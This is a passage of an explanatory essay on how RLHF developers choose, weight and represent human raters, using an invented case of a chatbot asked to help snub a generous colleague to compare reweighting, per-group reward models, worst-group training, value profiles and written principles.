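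The roles also call for different pools. For authority, the pool should match the population's proportions. For evidence about harm, a wide range of experience matters more, because a small group may notice harms that everyone else misses. González Barman and colleagues add that individual raters needn't be balanced, since a balanced result can emerge from contrasting perspectives. But in ordinary preference training, raters never see one another's reasons, and the reward model averages their choices. Benefiting from contrasting perspectives would probably require raters to discuss their choices or explain them in writing.

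Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for each quality and choosing the raters' role to suit that quality. Raters should provide evidence about facts when judging medical accuracy, and evidence about a community's views when judging offensiveness. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, extension and authority are both options. A company has a good claim to decide its product's tone, but a weaker one to decide how the product handles political controversy.

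### A generous colleague

Regard for others doesn't fall clearly into any of these categories. Suppose ten colleagues collect money for a leaving present. Nine give €10 each and one gives €50. The others feel shown up, and one of them asks a chatbot to write a message excluding the generous colleague from the next team dinner. One response contains the message, and the other suggests letting the matter go. Suppose also that 60% of raters in one country prefer the response with the message.

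The case is invented. Students in some cities punished generous contributors in the public goods game, but those experiments don't show that raters would approve of such punishment described in a text.

If the raters' role is extension, the answer depends on the designers. OpenAI's guidelines listed treating other people with kindness and respect as an example of harmless behaviour, so the 60% probably made a mistake under those guidelines. The designers should correct the labels or clarify the instructions.

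If the raters are supplying evidence about their community, the 60% is worth knowing. An assistant could use it to warn someone that a large gift may cause resentment. But people's approval of a snub is not in itself a reason to help with one. A reward model with a single score can't separate evidence of approval from a reason to help, so it would learn to score the exclusion message higher. A developer could instead ask raters to judge predictions of how colleagues would react, which would capture the same knowledge without rewarding the snub.

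The raters might also have evidence that the snub is justified. Perhaps large gifts put pressure on colleagues who can't afford to match them, in which case the objection shows concern for others. Or perhaps the raters dislike people who make them look stingy. Their choices would be the same either way, so the developer would need to ask for their reasons, as Community Alignment did for some comparisons.

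The strongest argument for following the majority is that raters have the authority to decide, but ordinary raters don't. Coyne argues that they would gain it only if they were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their judgments. Freelancers hired through an online marketplace usually meet neither condition. Even a proper sample would have limited discretion, and in this case the whole burden falls on one person whom the majority can always outvote. The majority's approval alone therefore seems too weak a reason for the reward model to favour the message.

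### The argument for representation

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that RLHF is a technique for putting values into a model and doesn't determine who should choose them. Either experts or the public could decide what the raters' data should contain. The most promising argument for the public, in their view, is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion. It has four premises:

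1. A model's values can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Experts have no other way to justify or prevent it.

For the first premise, they imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. Users who can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. The assistant coerces users only if it is their only practical way to shop. But switching helps only if the alternatives differ, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested all leaned towards the same values. The premise also covers only users. The generous colleague can't avoid the message by choosing a different chatbot, so an argument on that person's behalf has to be based on harm.

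The second premise rests on moral disagreement. A developer could justify imposing its values if it could prove them correct, but nobody can prove which values are correct on contested questions. One objection is that people this uncertain about morality can't be sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people can be more certain about some moral claims than others.

Experts might also have a rule for acting under uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance to a view on which helping with the snub is seriously wrong (−10) and a 30% chance to one on which it is mildly good (+2). The expected value is −6.4, so the assistant shouldn't help. Such a rule would weaken the second and fourth premises, but people would disagree about the numbers as much as they do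 about the snub.

The third premise has a circularity problem, because every democratic procedure assumes some values, such as equal votes, that a few of the people affected may reject. The principles everyone can accept may also be too thin to guide a model. As for the fourth premise, experts could prevent coercion without a vote if institutions ensured that people always had several differently aligned systems to choose from. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and favour combining them in at least some applications.

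Even if all four premises hold, the case for a representative rater pool also requires that hiring such a pool count as a democratic procedure. This premise seems the weakest. Raters usually judge isolated pairs of responses, without discussing them or knowing what general rule their choices will produce. A random sample of citizens who debated the rule itself would have a much better claim to speak for the public.

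### Weak institutions, majorities and imposed values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue against training AI on aggregated preferences at all. One of their reasons is that some attitudes are sensible reactions to bad institutions rather than defects of character, and an AI that learned them would help to keep those institutions bad. They cite World Values Survey data in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Antisocial punishment could be a similar case, since it was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law.

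The best reply is that people have to live with the institutions they have. Advice to rely on the courts may be useless where the courts don't work, and a rater there is right to mark it down. Developers also need evidence that an attitude is a reaction to institutions, because otherwise they could dismiss any unfamiliar view as one. That evidence is limited for antisocial punishment. Some of the figures Kazeev and Phan cite also measure beliefs instead of values. About nine in ten respondents in four Middle Eastern countries said that getting a job through personal connections was common, which doesn't mean they approved of it. The problem isn't confined to poor countries either, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge, since 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

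Another objection is that an average opinion has no moral authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences raters express from what is good for them and from what they would judge best overall, and warns that combining expressed preferences may not reflect either of the other two. The average also depends on whom it includes. According to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan cite, roughly 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment, but in some countries a majority do.

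Defenders of majorities sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which supports them only if people judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Among 101 independent judges, the majority will be right about 84% of the time if each has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. A shared culture can easily push everyone's errors in the same direction. A better defense is that representation is a fair way to settle questions that nobody can settle by proof, even though it doesn't guarantee correct answers. That supports giving a representative pool the final say on some contested questions, but not on whether a medicine is safe or whether one person's interests count.

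The opposite worry is that excluding a view imposes someone else's. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, describe how the opinions of a few can be presented as universal principles, and note that critics have called even human rights intrinsically Western. If a developer in San Francisco removes the ratings of the 60% who approved of the snub, it replaces their view of office life with its own.

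Kazeev and Phan reply that some standards don't depend on what any population prefers. They propose a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, each of which developers can check against something other than approval. Above that minimum, they would let AI adapt to local values. The proposal deals well with bribery but doesn't settle the case of the generous colleague, because excluding someone from dinner can be honest and legal. Much of regard for others would be left to local values.

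A more general reply is that including the view also imposes something, but on the colleague. Neither choice is neutral, so developers should say openly which views they exclude and why, and give people a way to contest the decision.

### Quotas, weights and the reference population

A developer who wants a representative pool can set quotas, recruiting raters until each group supplies its intended share of judgements. If it has already collected the data, it can give each judgement a weight equal to

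w = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

The reward model then minimises the weighted sum of its losses, Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ, where each loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction on classifiers of offensive tweets. They simulated a population split equally between stricter and more lenient people, and a pool with three strict and six lenient judgements of each tweet. The formula gives strict judgements a weight of 1.5 and lenient ones 0.75, so they counted every strict judgement twice. The corrected classifier's probabilities matched the share of people who found a tweet offensive about as well as a classifier trained on a balanced pool did. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction helped only on ambiguous tweets.

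In Eckman and colleagues' study, the makeup of the pool hardly affected how often the classifiers gave the right yes-or-no answer. That is less reassuring for reward models, where the size of the gap between two responses' scores matters as well as which response scores higher. Eckman and colleagues did not test reward models or real differences between groups.

To calculate the weights, developers first have to decide which population the pool should represent. Users are the natural choice for a product meant to please them, but this leaves out people who can't afford it. Citizens are easier to count, because censuses record them, and they already share laws and institutions. The people a system affects fit the moral argument best, because they include third parties such as the generous colleague, but nobody has a list of them.

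No single population seems right for every question. Users have the best claim to decide an assistant's tone, citizens to decide how it should handle their country's politics, and everyone affected to decide about harm to third parties.

The choice also affects how much the developer can learn from the data. Suppose raters in country A supplied 900 judgements of a pair of responses and raters in country B supplied 100. As in the earlier two-group example, 80% of A and 40% of B prefer the more generous response. The population shares below are invented.

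| Reference population | Share from A and B | Weights for A and B | Effective number of judgements | Share preferring the generous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pool as hired) | 90% and 10% | 1 and 1 | 1,000 | 76% ± 1.3 |
| Users | 80% and 20% | 0.89 and 2 | 900 | 72% ± 1.4 |
| Citizens of both countries | 50% and 50% | 0.56 and 5 | 360 | 60% ± 2.5 |
| People affected | 30% and 70% | 0.33 and 7 | 200 | 52% ± 3.5 |

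The effective number is the size of an equally weighted sample that would give about the same precision. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, gives Kish's formula for the loss of precision, which is equivalent to

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For citizens, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective number is 1,000,000 / 2,778, or 360. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors in percentage points. If the reference population is the people affected, the developer can't tell with any confidence which response most of them prefer.

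The real precision would be even lower, because one rater usually supplies many judgements. If four people supplied all 100 judgements from country B, they would hold 70% of the weight in the last row. A quota of 300 judgements from A and 700 from B would avoid unequal weights, but the developer would have to find enough raters in B. Neither weighting nor a quota helps if the raters in B are all urban graduates who think differently from other people in their country.

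Weights can also work against each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests using the same weighted loss to give less influence to inconsistent raters. If raters in B were less consistent because they were working in a second language, reducing their influence would undo part of the population weighting. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models trained on real human preferences, with a target dataset as the guide, so whoever chooses that dataset decides whose preferences count.

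### Separate reward models for each group

Weighting still produces one score for everyone. A developer can instead fit a reward model r_g to each group's choices and combine the scores afterwards, for example as

R = Σ P_g × r_g

where P_g is the group's share of the population. This keeps disagreements visible and lets the developer change the shares without collecting new data. But the scores don't have a common unit, so groups with more consistent raters still have more influence.

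*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists further problems. It is often unclear which group a person belongs to, small groups have too little data, and large ones hide disagreements among their members. The benefit may also be small, as it was in the PRISM experiment with seven countries.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the comparisons to work out what the groups' shares could be, so it doesn't need group labels. For instance, if 60% of people prefer response X to Y and 45% prefer X to Z, at most 45% can have X as their favourite. The method then trains the assistant to give responses in proportion to these possible shares. Minorities keep some influence, but users asking the same question may get conflicting answers. In the generous colleague case, an exactly proportional assistant would write the message 60% of the time, which would satisfy neither side.

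### Putting the worst-off group first

Developers who worry about minorities can train the assistant to maximise the lowest average reward of any group:

max over assistants of (min over groups of the average of r_g)

A related method changes DPO so that training concentrates on the group whose preferences the model fits worst. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of training methods, gives its objective as

min over models of (max over weights of Σ w_g × L_g) + λ × drift

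L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's choices. The weights add up to 1 and shift towards groups with a high loss. λ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The main drawback of maximising the lowest reward is that a small gain for one group can outweigh a large loss for everyone else. Suppose response X is worth 10 to group A and 2 to group B, while Y is worth 6 to A and 3 to B. This method selects Y, even if A makes up 90% of the population and the average reward falls from 9.2 to 5.7. In the DPO version, a group can also have a high loss simply because its raters were tired and chose inconsistently. Training would keep concentrating on those choices, even though no model can fit them well.

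Small groups also provide little data for learning their rewards. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the standard method performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Their alternative learns what the groups' judgements have in common instead of fitting each group separately, and improved the win rate by up to 20%.

"Worst-off" here means the group of raters least satisfied with the responses, not the poorest people or those whom a response would hurt most. If the raters who approved of the snub were the least satisfied group, this method would move the assistant towards writing the message. The method protects third parties only if some group of raters cares about them.

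### Value profiles

Developers could also describe raters by their values instead of their nationality. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of values that would explain those ratings. A second model then predicted from this description how the person would rate other items. The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a rater reduced prediction error for people the model had not seen in training.

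On four large datasets, covering opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarised. Demographic details generally helped little, except in a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Sorting raters into two groups by profile kept 60% of the useful information for toxicity and 51% for the opinion survey, but the other two datasets were harder to divide. The results for chat preferences in PRISM were too noisy for firm conclusions.

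A developer could use value profiles to check whether a pool contains, for example, both people who favour friends and people who treat strangers equally. But censuses don't record these profiles, so calculating population weights would require a new survey. Building a profile also requires several ratings from each person, and may reveal religious or political views that raters would prefer to keep private. Profiles only describe disagreement, so someone still has to decide how much weight each one should get.

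Developers can also wait until the assistant answers to decide how much weight each group's values get. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model generate several perspectives for each demographic group, then compares combining them by population weight, equally, and by inverted population weight. Equal weights suit developers who want a range of views, while population weights suit those who want representation. Because a model generates the perspectives, they may reflect the model's assumptions about a group more than the views of the group's members.

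### Written principles

Developers can also replace raters' free judgement with written principles that a language model applies, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than relying on crowd workers' choices, because the public can read the principles and debate them. It also cites a 2023 Anthropic project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write the principles. The resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

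In Coyne's terms, principles written by a company are extension, while principles chosen by a representative body can carry some authority. Choosing principles seems a better use of a representative sample than making thousands of isolated comparisons. Its members could discuss whether an assistant should help to punish someone for being generous, hear from people who have been punished this way, and agree on a rule.

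The main drawback of written principles is that someone or something still has to interpret them. "Respect the user's wishes" favours writing the message, and "treat other people with kindness" favours refusing. When principles conflict, the result depends on the language model applying them, which may favour one over another because of values from its pretraining that nobody chose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes checking this by comparing the choices of language models and reward models with those of human annotators. Developers who adopt written principles would therefore still need some human raters, at least to check how the model applies them.
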